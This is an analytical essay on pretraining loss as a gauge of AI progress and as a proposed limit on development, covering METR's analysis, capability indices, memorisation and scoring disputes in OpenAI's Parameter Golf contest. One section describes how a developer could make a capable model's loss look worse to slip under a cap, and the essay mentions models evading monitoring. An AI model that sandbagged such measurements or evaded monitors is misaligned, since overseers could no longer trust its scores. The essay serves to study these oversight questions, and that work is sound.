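METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities of AI models, analysed the record two days after it appeared. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the first rate and just under one at the second. They left out OpenAI's latest model, which the company hadn't released.

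The ratio is less certain than it looks because the first rate is so small. If that rate were 0.030 instead of 0.022, the second line would be only about five times as steep as the first. METR now estimates a four- to tenfold acceleration, depending on the fit, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The first line also averages over two very different periods. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and then hardly at all. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a lower loss, but GPT-5.5 only matched it a year later. Apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they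 answer. The steep fall started with GPT-5.3.

Some of this shape could come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear whether the published losses correct for this. If the newer tokens covered 5% more code on average, a loss of 0.904 per new token would equal 0.861 per old token, and the chart would understate progress in 2024. This could make the flat stretch look flatter than it was, but a tokenizer change in 2024 can't explain a break in 2026.

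OpenAI also acknowledges that it has little held-out data, so the result may depend on quirks in a small amount of code. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has suggested that the shape of the graph may be an artefact of the measurement. *Don't Worry About the Vase* calls this possible but unlikely.

### Three explanations for the faster fall

The least dramatic explanation is that OpenAI released several years of delayed progress at once. In *gw's Shortform*, short posts on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that public information already accounts for most of the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together. GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later, by gw's estimate. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months,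 so OpenAI would have had time to fix its pretraining problems, apply the accumulated research, and then scale up with unused computing power.

On this account, the average over the whole period is more informative than either line. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to November 2026, the loss fell from 0.91 to about 0.76, or roughly 0.04 a year, which is about twice METR's first rate and a quarter of its second. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

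Ord has a different explanation, which Ivanov reports and tries to test in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. OpenAI measures loss only on code, and developers now emphasize code more in training. A company that replaced some of the prose in its training mix with code would lower its loss on a codebase even if its models learned no faster. Raschka lists the amount of code in the mix among the decisions that may produce future pretraining gains.

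Ivanov calculated open models' losses on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, all newer than the models' training data. The three losses correlated strongly, so Ivanov thinks that using code rather than other text matters little. This is some evidence against Ord's explanation, but it comes from differences between many developers' models, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI's loss on prose also began to fall faster in February 2026. OpenAI could settle this by scoring the same 13 models on recent prose.

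The third explanation is that AI has begun to speed up the research. Pachocki's remarks about AI contributing to pretraining fit this, and it would have the largest consequences. If the faster fall in loss came from a backlog of delayed research, it should slow again once the backlog runs out. If AI were producing the improvements, and better models produced more of them, the fall should continue at the new rate or get steeper. The data covered only about nine months after the break, which is too little to distinguish these explanations. The unreleased model at the end of OpenAI's record has an even lower loss than GPT-6.2, but one more model isn't enough either.

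Anthropic's loss curve is an independent check on OpenAI's, but we can compare only their shapes, because each company measures loss on its own data in its own units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll's account of METR's update, this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was almost flat.

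This favours gw's explanation for the size of OpenAI's break, since Anthropic had no long delay and its break is smaller. But OpenAI's delays can't explain why Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report, describes three unreleased models at the end of Anthropic's curve, from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors. A shift towards code or help from AI at both companies could have caused these faster declines. Delayed research probably explains much of OpenAI's steep line, but the published records don't show how much each of the other causes contributed.

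### Why the capability indices show no matching break

If loss tracks ability, a sudden improvement in loss should show up in test results. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, did start rising faster, but at a different time from the improvement in loss. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the index, reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures of ability. Fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models predicted unseen data best. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

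So the index began rising faster in late 2024, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. When the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index showed a matching change in trend.

Techkoll describes an explanation that three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed on 5 December. Models differ in their base loss and in how well they use many output tokens, for example in a long chain of reasoning. A model that gets better at using them can score higher on benchmarks even if its base loss hardly changes. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so either kind of progress raises the score. The balance between the two has varied over time among OpenAI's models.

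Suppose, using invented numbers, that an index rises by 14 points every year. In 2025, 12 of those points might come from better use of long outputs and 2 from better base models. In 2026, the split might be 7 and 7. The index would follow a straight line even though the base loss curve bent sharply.

METR publishes such notes with less review than its reports, and they don't necessarily represent the organisation's view. The explanation also requires that progress in using long outputs happened to slow down at about the time that pretraining sped up. A company might cause both changes by moving staff and computing power from reinforcement learning back to pretraining. If the explanation is right, tests that require an immediate answer should show a break in 2026 even though the general indices don't.

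The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, separates the ECI trend by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Many people attributed Anthropic's doubling to the help its researchers were getting from coding agents, but nobody had given that explanation for OpenAI's, which happened when agents were much weaker. nostalgebraist suggests that both companies went through the same change, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, about a year apart. If so, the breaks in the capability indices reflect post-training and are poor evidence about whether AI is speeding up pretraining research.

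### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan compares losses with scores on AECI, an internal Anthropic index. The figures below are his, taken from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report. The Claude models' losses are on a different scale from the others.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
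| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three | 140 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their losses differ by only 0.002. At the ECI's recent rate of 14 points a year, if the two scales are similar, that is more than a year and a half of progress at the frontier. They do seem similar, since Epoch's public index gives o1 and o3 scores of 142.67 and 147.06. The gap between reasoning and ordinary models is therefore unlikely to be a peculiarity of Anthropic's index.

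Part of this result is true by definition, since post-training can't change a base model's loss. GPT-4o and o1 presumably have equal losses because they share a base model or have very similar ones. The comparison is informative because later training added so much ability.

The reason is that the loss counts only the probability a base model gives the text without first working anything out. Suppose a test file contains the line "17 × 23 = 391". The base model has to predict the answer as soon as it reaches the equals sign, and might give 391 a probability of 5%. A model that has learned to reason can first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 3 is 51, and then add them, so it gets the right answer nearly every time. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity.

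GPT-4.5's results show that base loss still matters. Neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o is a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o, with a loss 0.028 lower. But GPT-4.5 scores 12 points lower than o3, a reasoning model with a worse base model. Loss may be quite a good guide to relative ability among models with similar post-training. Huang and colleagues' benchmark study compared models before post-training, which may be one reason its correlations were so strong.

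### How much would a limit on loss slow progress?

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after they have reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. According to 杨, one such milestone might be a new generation of tools for monitoring a model's chain of thought.

A limit on loss would take efficiency gains in pretraining into account, which a limit on computing power would not. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who prefers perplexity because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would therefore not have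 affected those models, however capable they were.

Ivanov tried to estimate how much such a limit would slow progress. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He then fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its base model's loss, adjusted for the tokenizer, and its release date:

ECI score = constant − a × base-model loss + b × release date

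The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.90). Among models with the same base loss, scores rose by b = 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so b is 52% of the total (range 35% to 75%). The remaining 6.4 points a year came with lower loss. Ivanov concludes from this that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to closed models.

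The estimate of 6.9 is far from certain. With 19 models, it is sensitive to which ones are in the sample, and restricting the sample to a single developer changes it more than other variations do. Loss is also an imperfect measure of how good a base model is. Since base models improved over time, the formula may attribute some of their improvement to the release date, which would make 6.9 too high.

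It may also be too low for companies like OpenAI. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, so the AECI score rose by 22 points in 11 months at almost constant loss. That may have been a one-off gain from the introduction of reasoning models, but it shows how much the score can rise under a cap. Ivanov's models also came from developers who were free to improve pretraining, whereas under a cap, companies would move people and computing power to whatever was still allowed, and progress there could speed up.

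### Objections from OpenAI, Anthropic and outside

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four challenges that Pachocki himself names: losses are hard to compare between companies, they don't correspond to tests that developers can act on, they don't reflect advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go.

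The last problem arises because the entropy of the test code, which is the lowest average loss a model can reach on it, is unknown, like that of English. Pachocki warns that near this minimum, a small reduction in loss may come with a very large gain in ability. Limits set at evenly spaced losses might therefore allow much larger steps in ability as the loss approaches the minimum.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for example in forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. A company could manipulate its loss to look worse without making its model weaker. And a limit on loss would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he says "may be a more dangerous path".

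凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports his reason, which is that Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents with its models. If loss were the only criterion, a limit just below 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable and had gone through more of the reinforcement learning that worries him.

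Besides loss, Kaplan would track the overall ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) similarly argues that AI's share of development work and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures. Loss would be easier to turn into a limit than either list, because it is a single number that a company can calculate in the same way for every model, whereas a score for evading monitoring depends on the tests someone has thought of.

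### The AI Futures Project's assessment

Larsen, Lifland and Westover work at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. They consider a simple version of the proposal, in which companies stop training models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They think this would be good, but not as good as other ways to slow AI development.

Larsen and colleagues are less worried than Kaplan about comparing companies. They think a third party could quite easily make a shared dataset and test every company's models on it. That would remove the difference in test data, but the tokenizers would still differ. The dataset would also have to stay out of everyone's training, and someone would have to run the tests. Pachocki's essay doesn't say who should enforce the limits. The Rupture Brief notes that Kaplan's reply, unlike OpenAI's essays, proposes placing outside evaluators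 inside the companies.

They also don't mind much that nobody knows where to set the limit, because they want development to slow down immediately. They worry more that post-training alone might turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build smarter systems despite the limit. Lasting limits would therefore have to cover more than perplexity.

Their other main worry is overhang, their term for progress that researchers have discovered but not used. A cap on trained models doesn't stop anyone from looking for better training methods. At METR's rate for 2026, a company that waited a year could accumulate enough improvements to lower its loss by about 0.16, then use them all in its first model after the cap ended. Someone might also steal or leak the methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues would like the proposal much better if it also restricted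 research on pretraining algorithms.

They still favour the cap without that addition. Almost every way of slowing AI development leaves some overhang, and the delay is worth having unless the later catch-up does more harm than the extra time does good. Companies might also keep the limits or lift them gradually. They think leaving out post-training makes the proposal incomplete, but harmful only if it displaces a better one. They expect the benefit of having any real standard to outweigh that risk.

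This seems to answer Kaplan's first drawback better than his third. A cap that covers only half of progress may still be worthwhile, but not if it pushes companies towards training that makes models less trustworthy. Nobody in this exchange has measured how much effort a cap would shift, or whether a model with more reinforcement learning on a weaker base is more dangerous than one with less on a stronger base.

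The loss record is useful for Pachocki's narrower purpose of tracking pretraining. If a company's loss falls on the same held-out code, with the same tokenizer, its base models are predicting that code better. Judging by GPT-4.5, such models also seem to give post-training a better start. But a company's products can keep improving while its loss stays flat. Someone who saw only OpenAI's losses from 2023 to 2025 would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

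## What can change a compression score without changing understanding?

A model's loss can change while its abilities stay the same, and the reverse can also happen. The model may have memorised the test text, or trained on text in a similar style. It may have improved only on words that don't matter. The people who compute the score can also get it wrong, by accident or on purpose.

### How much a model can memorise

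Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) isolated memorisation in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small GPT-style models on random data. Each training sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token took 11 bits to encode and a sequence took 704. No pattern connected one sequence to another, so any bits a trained model saved on these sequences had to come from memory.

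The savings grew with the amount of training data until they levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters could store about 25 million bits, or 36,000 sequences. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

These figures are lower bounds, since better training might fit more information into the model. They also depend on the set-up. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li found about 2 bits per parameter using invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits for a version of the experiment with random labels.

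With real text, a low code length can also come from general knowledge. A model that can calculate 2¹⁰⁰ can compress the answer without having seen it. Morris and colleagues therefore counted as memorized only the bits a model saved beyond what a reference model could save, usually a larger one trained on much more text. Models mostly memorized small datasets. Loss on new text got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity and improved quickly once the dataset exceeded it. One theory is that a model that has reached its capacity can only keep improving by storing what its examples have in common.

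Memorisation barely affects a large model's average loss over its whole training corpus. Meta's Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token. But a test file of 100 million tokens, at 3 bits each, takes only 300 million bits, about 1% of that capacity, so the model has enough capacity to memorise the file if it appears in the corpus many times.

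It is hard to tell from the loss alone whether a text was in the training data. The standard test classifies any text with a loss below a chosen cutoff as training data. For a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, this test scored 0.96 when the model was trained on 19 million examples and 0.55 when it was trained on 171 million. Random guessing would score 0.5. Morris and colleagues predict that the test will do no better than guessing on modern models, which train on at least 100 tokens per parameter. Their prediction is for an average text that appears once in the training data, so a file that was copied many times might still be detectable.

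### Text from before and after the training cutoff

The date of a text is more useful, because a model can't have memorised something written after its training data ended. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) scored 14 open models on material from 2017 to 2023, including news, code, research papers and monthly versions of the same 500 Wikipedia articles. It treated 2023 as the period after training. The figures below give the compressed size of the Wikipedia articles as a percentage of the original.

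| Compressor | 2017–2022 | 2023 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 7.42 | 7.75 | +0.33 |
| LLaMA 13B | 6.41 | 6.98 | +0.57 |
| LLaMA 65B | 3.57 | 4.67 | +1.10 |
| gzip | 37.78 | 37.66 | −0.12 |

gzip learns nothing in advance, so its result shows that the 2023 articles weren't harder to compress in themselves. The change was larger for larger models, which is what we would expect from memorisation, because they have more room for it. LLaMA 65B also compressed the older Wikipedia text to half the percentage it managed for news from the same years. The table probably understates the effect, since a 2023 version of an article keeps many sentences from earlier versions.

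Gzip also did worse on BBC news from 2023, but its compressed size rose by about 2%, compared with 10% for LLaMA 65B. Part of the remaining difference must come from events and names that didn't appear in any earlier text, so lost memorisation can't explain all of it. On research papers, every model did slightly better in 2023 than before. Li and colleagues suggest this is because academic writing styles change little.

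The period the test text comes from can change which model looks better. LLaMA 7B compressed Wikipedia better than Mistral 7B over all seven years (7.46% against 7.54%, where lower is better), but worse in 2023 (7.75% against 7.64%). But Mistral 7B came out seven months later and its developer didn't publish a training cutoff date, so it may have been trained on some of the 2023 text. A fair comparison requires text newer than every model's training data.

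### Training data that resembles the test

A model can also compress a test text better after training on similar text, even if the test text was not in its training data. Suppose one model trained mainly on British newspapers and another on American ones, and the test text is British. The first model might give the word "colour" a probability of 0.95 and the second 0.05. The word then takes 0.07 bits with the first model and 4.3 with the second, although the models don't differ in their understanding of colour. The same happens with date formats, copyright notices and code indentation.

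The first model does predict the test text better, so its score is correct as a measure of compression and misleading only as a measure of ability. One way to check whether a gap in scores reflects ability is to train both models briefly on a sample of similar text and then score them on the rest. This should almost immediately remove a gap caused by spelling habits, but probably not one caused by reasoning ability.

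A fixed test text favours whichever training collection it most resembles, which makes it hard to measure how much training data have improved. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined published training recipes, from GPT-2's in 2019 to OLMo 2's in 2025, with public text collections from the same years. The oldest collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, while the newest drew on far more of the web and used a trained classifier to select pages. To avoid favouring one collection, Patel and Han compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, instead of a fixed text.

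They found that better data had cut the computing power needed to reach the same score by a factor of about 12, while better model recipes had cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, and adding them together explained 88% of the variation in scores.

Benchmarks gave noisier results than loss would have, so Patel and Han trained some models several times. Benchmarks may also have a similar resemblance problem. If developers choose web pages for the newer collections because those pages raise scores on tests like these, the collections have an advantage that may not carry over to other tasks.

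The largest models in the experiment used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of the 10²⁶ mentioned as a possible limit for frontier models. Patel and Han think careful selection may matter less for large models because they have spare capacity. They also point out that much research on model design makes larger training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment on small models can't measure.

### Every bit counts the same

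Suppose a medical report has 1,000 routine tokens and one that gives the diagnosis. One model raises the probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.01 to 0.9, which saves about 6.5 bits (log₂ 90). A second model leaves that probability at 0.01 but saves about 0.01 bits on each routine token, for example by raising its probability from 0.900 to 0.906, for a total of about 10 bits. The second model gets the better compression score, even though a doctor would want the first.

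We can find such cases by scoring the decisive tokens separately and checking whether the model gives the right answer a higher probability than plausible wrong ones. But someone has to choose those tokens, so the result is closer to a benchmark score than to a measure of compression alone.

A more general objection is that most of the abilities people care about might depend on the last tiny part of the loss above the entropy of the text. A model could then be very close to the best possible score and still lack them, and the difference might be too small to measure. Suppose the code lengths that two models give to the same token typically differ by half a bit, at random. With a million independent test tokens, the uncertainty in their average difference would be about 0.0005 bits. To detect a real difference of 0.0001 bits with reasonable confidence, we would need about 100 million tokens.

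Lower loss has so far brought new abilities, long before models came close to any known minimum. Du and colleagues found that exam scores began to rise once loss fell below a certain level, and OpenAI's models with the lowest losses have solved open problems in mathematics. There is also reason to expect this to continue. Once a model predicts common phrases and grammar almost perfectly, it can save few more bits on them, so more of any later improvement has to come from difficult tokens.

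The two arguments are compatible, because the reply is about losses that models have already reached and the objection is about the loss that remains. If both are right, further small reductions in loss could bring the large gains in ability that Pachocki warns about.

### Structure and noise

A test text also contains bits that no model can save. Which bits these are depends on how much computing power the model has, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* builds this into its definitions. Take every two-part description of some data whose model runs within a fixed computing limit, and choose the shortest. Its length has two parts:

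shortest description = epiplexity + time-bounded entropy

Epiplexity is the number of bits in the model. These bits hold the structure that an observer with a given amount of computing power can learn from the data. Time-bounded entropy is the number of bits still needed to encode the data once the model is known, and these bits look random to the same observer.

A pseudorandom generator can stretch a 256-bit seed into a one-gigabyte file. The file's Kolmogorov complexity is tiny, but for an observer who can't work out the seed, the file has almost no epiplexity and 8 billion bits of time-bounded entropy.

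In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules turn cells on a grid on and off. An observer with enough computing power can simulate every step from the rules, but one with less has to learn which shapes appear, how they move and what happens when they meet. Describing these patterns can take more bits than describing the rules.

A simple estimate of epiplexity is the area between a model's loss curve during training and its final loss, which is also the extra code length due to learning in a prequential code. In the paper's experiments, some ways of ordering the same data raised epiplexity and improved performance on different kinds of data, despite a worse training loss, so choosing the model with the lowest loss would have selected the one that had learned less of use elsewhere. Epiplexity also helped explain why training on text transfers more widely than training on images. But it measures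 only how much structure a model has learned, and that structure may be irrelevant to a particular task.

Noise in the test file can also make scores misleading. A random access key written with 64 different characters takes 6 bits per character with any model. If such keys make up 2% of a file, they add 0.12 bits per byte, a fifth of the total for a model that scores 0.60. Two models can still be compared on that file, but their scores cannot be compared with scores on a file without keys. Scoring the file again with keys and similar strings removed would show how much they affect the result.

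### Making a capable model look weak

If regulators or companies set a limit on loss, a developer might want a worse score. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, and an event with zero probability has an infinite code length. A single Z in the test text therefore makes the model's perplexity infinite, even though the model could still be extremely capable.

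An auditor would notice this at once, but a developer could be more subtle and move a fifth of the probability at every position to a token that never occurs. Each correct token would keep 80% of its former probability, so the loss would rise by 0.22 nats. If OpenAI's published losses are in nats, this would raise a model's loss from 0.76 to 0.98, about the level of GPT-3.5. The developer could recover the original model just by blocking the unused token.

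Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model briefly to bring out any ability the company has hidden. Such training would quickly undo both tricks. Other cases are less clear. A company might have good reasons to train on a different objective, such as predicting several tokens at once, or to use an unusual tokenizer. It might also train on data that raise the loss in a way that brief training can't easily reverse. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to catch the most blatant cases, and hope the standard can improve over time.

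### Scoring disputes in Parameter Golf

OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest showed how many ways there are to improve a compression score. It ran from March to April 2026. Participants had ten minutes on eight H100 chips to train a model, and the model and its code had to fit into 16 MB. The winner was the model with the fewest bits per byte on held-out web text. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 people. The best verified score fell from 1.2244 to about 1.06.

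Some of this improvement came from changing the scoring procedure within the rules. The starting program cut the text into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, so tokens near the beginning of a block had almost no context. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports that overlapping blocks, which gave each scored token at least 960 tokens of context, saved 0.032 bits per byte, about a fifth of the total improvement, with no change to the model. Li and colleagues similarly found that overlapping blocks of about 2,000 tokens scored better than separate blocks of 8,000.

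Other scores were impossible. In *Record*, RoyiRa (2026) claimed 0.1003 bits per byte for a model that had scored 1.127 before the final additions. One addition was a cache, a table of which tokens had followed similar passages earlier in the text. An organiser rejected the entry because the cache used the token it was supposed to predict and the resulting probabilities were not properly normalised.

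Probabilities that add up to more than one make any outcome appear to need too few bits. For example, a model that gives each of four possible tokens a probability of 0.9 appears to need only 0.15 bits whichever one occurs. But an arithmetic coder couldn't use these probabilities, because it gives each token a slice of the interval from 0 to 1. Four slices that each cover 90% of the interval would overlap, and the receiver couldn't tell which token the sender meant.

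A blog history of the contest, also called *Parameter Golf*, describes a less obvious version of this error. Some participants mixed their model's predictions with those of an older compression method that works on single bytes, and split each token's probability evenly among its bytes to do it. A four-byte token with a probability of 1/16 got 1/2 for each byte, because 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16. But if sixteen such tokens start with different bytes, the probabilities for the first byte add up to 8 instead of 1. With the correct conversion, the older method gave no improvement.

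This casts some doubt on a finding by Paudel and Sheshappanavar. They found that, among the better entries, mixing in statistics on short token sequences gave the clearest benefit, 0.080 bits per byte. They excluded 48 scores below 0.9 as probable leaks, but participants reported most of the remaining scores themselves. Some entries between 0.9 and 1.0 may have contained the same errors.

Another dispute involved fitting a model to the same text it was scored on. In *Return to the Competition*, one participant describes adjusting 1,536 numbers to fit each group of 96 tokens and then scoring the model on those tokens, which lowered his design's score from 1.12 to 0.74 bits per byte. The permitted version, which used only earlier tokens for the adjustment, as a real decoder would have to, scored 1.1775. That is slightly worse than the 1.1602 he got without any adjustment, although he reports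 it as an improvement.

On the last day, several entries scored as low as 1.043, when the best valid score was 1.0576. A wrong default setting in a widely copied script had put 40,000 of the 50,000 test documents into the training data. The gain was small, presumably because such a small model can memorise little, but it was more than ten times the margin by which the eventual winner beat 1.0576.

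Most participants used AI coding agents. According to OpenAI, when an invalid entry scored unusually well, other agents sometimes copied its idea and developed it further.

During the contest, the participants agreed on four rules. A prediction may depend only on earlier tokens, its probabilities must add up to one, the model must score a passage before learning from it, and it may score each token only once. These are essentially the conditions under which a receiver could decode the text.

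### Checks for a published score

- **Decode a sample.** Compress part of the test text and recover it exactly on a separate machine that has never had the text. This catches overlapping probabilities and any use of the answers.
- **Use new text.** It should be newer than every model's training data, with near-copies of older text removed. A gzip score for the same text shows whether it is unusually easy or hard.
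- **Publish the scoring procedure.** This includes the context length, the overlap between blocks and the byte count. The contest's rules, in *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, required entrants to prove that their scores were correct, because a tokenizer that miscounts bytes can improve a score unfairly.
- **Break the score down.** Separate results for different kinds of text, with margins of error, make it easier to spot a gain that comes only from familiar formatting.
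- **Let outsiders repeat the test.** OpenAI reproduced every record entry in the contest itself. For a limit on loss, outsiders would also need access to the training code and data, and permission to train the model briefly to see how far its loss falls.

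## Does a model that compresses well understand what it compresses?

A good compression score shows that a model has found patterns in its data, but not what the patterns are about. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's astronomical observations to three laws, from which anyone can calculate where Venus will be next month. A stenographer could also shorten Brahe's catalogue by abbreviating recurring words, but would learn nothing about Venus. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) uses this contrast to explain why compression and understanding are closely related but not the same.

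### Three views of compression and understanding

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin, one of the founders of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, equates the two in his slogan "comprehension is compression". Sutskever, who holds a similar view, gives the example of a detective story whose last word is the culprit's name. To predict that word well, a model needs some grasp of the facts, lies and motives in the story.

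In *Understanding as Compression*, the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld argues that people understand something to the extent that they have a compact representation of it and can also derive useful information from that representation. On this view, a student who can apply one formula for falling objects understands more than a student who has memorised a table of the same results.

Queloz and Beckmann think compression follows from understanding. In their view, to understand a subject is to have a mental model of how its parts are related. Such a model makes the facts more predictable, and we don't need to store what we can predict. They call compression the "shadow" of understanding. But we can't reliably infer understanding from compression, because the same data can contain several kinds of structure. A program that makes .zip files finds real patterns in repeated strings and common symbols,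 but not in what the text describes. For a language model, the question is how much of its compression comes from patterns in wording, in grammar, and in the things people write about.

A shorter description isn't always easier to understand. Logicians can define "and", "or" and "not" using a single operation, NAND, which means "not both". "A or B" then becomes "(A NAND A) NAND (B NAND B)". This shortens the list of basic operations but lengthens almost every expression. Description length reflects this trade-off because it counts both the list and the expressions. But logicians did learn something about logic by discovering that one operation is enough, so whether a compression shows understanding also depends on what we want to understand.

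Human knowledge often takes the form of a few short principles. Queloz and Beckmann think this is partly because people have to demonstrate their competence to others and teach it. Training for predictive accuracy alone creates no such pressure, so they expect it to produce "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated to explain. If they are right, the fact that nobody can read a network's weights is not evidence that it understands nothing.

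### The lookup table and the efficient learner

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would converse as well as a person just by looking up its replies, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence. A similar table of next-token probabilities would get the best possible compression score if we didn't count the size of the table.

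The size of the table answers much of this objection. Even if only two tokens were sensible at each position, a table for texts of 300 tokens would need 2³⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A model with a trillion weights can't be such a table, so to predict new text it has to reuse what it has stored. But it could still reuse thousands of narrow rules that work in familiar cases and contradict one another elsewhere. Block's example is therefore still a good reason not to infer how a system works from good behaviour alone.

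François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, raises a different objection, that skill is the wrong thing to measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what a system started with and how much experience it had. A developer can make a system skilled at almost any particular task by giving it enough training data. Chollet also considers a task harder to generalise to if the shortest program that solves its training examples leaves out more of what the new cases require. Even ideal compression of past data may therefore not be enough to handle new cases.

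A prequential code partly answers this objection because it is shorter when a model learns quickly, and CompressARC solved some of Chollet's own puzzles by compressing them. But a finished model's loss doesn't measure how quickly the model learned, and like the guarantees for generalisation, the loss applies only to data of the same kind.

These arguments suggest that, besides scoring well, a system that understands a city's streets should still find its way when a road is closed. One that understands gravity should be able to work out forces as well as positions. Each system's answers should also fit a single street map or a single law, rather than a different one for each question. Researchers have tested these abilities in models small enough to train from scratch, in settings where the correct map or law is known.

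### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained Transformers on routes between the pickup and drop-off points of New York taxi rides. Each route listed a start, a destination and a compass direction for each street taken. The training data did not include the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with distances varied to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks through the city.

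The models all did well by ordinary measures. Nearly 100% of their top predictions for the next direction were legal. For pairs of places that weren't in the training data, 96% to 99% of their complete routes were valid, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. A simple formula applied to the models' internal activity could usually identify the current intersection.

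Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models treated the same place consistently. Two taxis at the same intersection with the same destination have the same legal continuations, even if they arrived by different streets, so a model with a correct map should accept the same continuations for both. If the taxis are at different intersections, the model should identify continuations that are legal from only one of them.

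| Training routes | Next direction legal | Same place treated consistently | Differences between places recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with traffic | about 100% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 50% | 100% |

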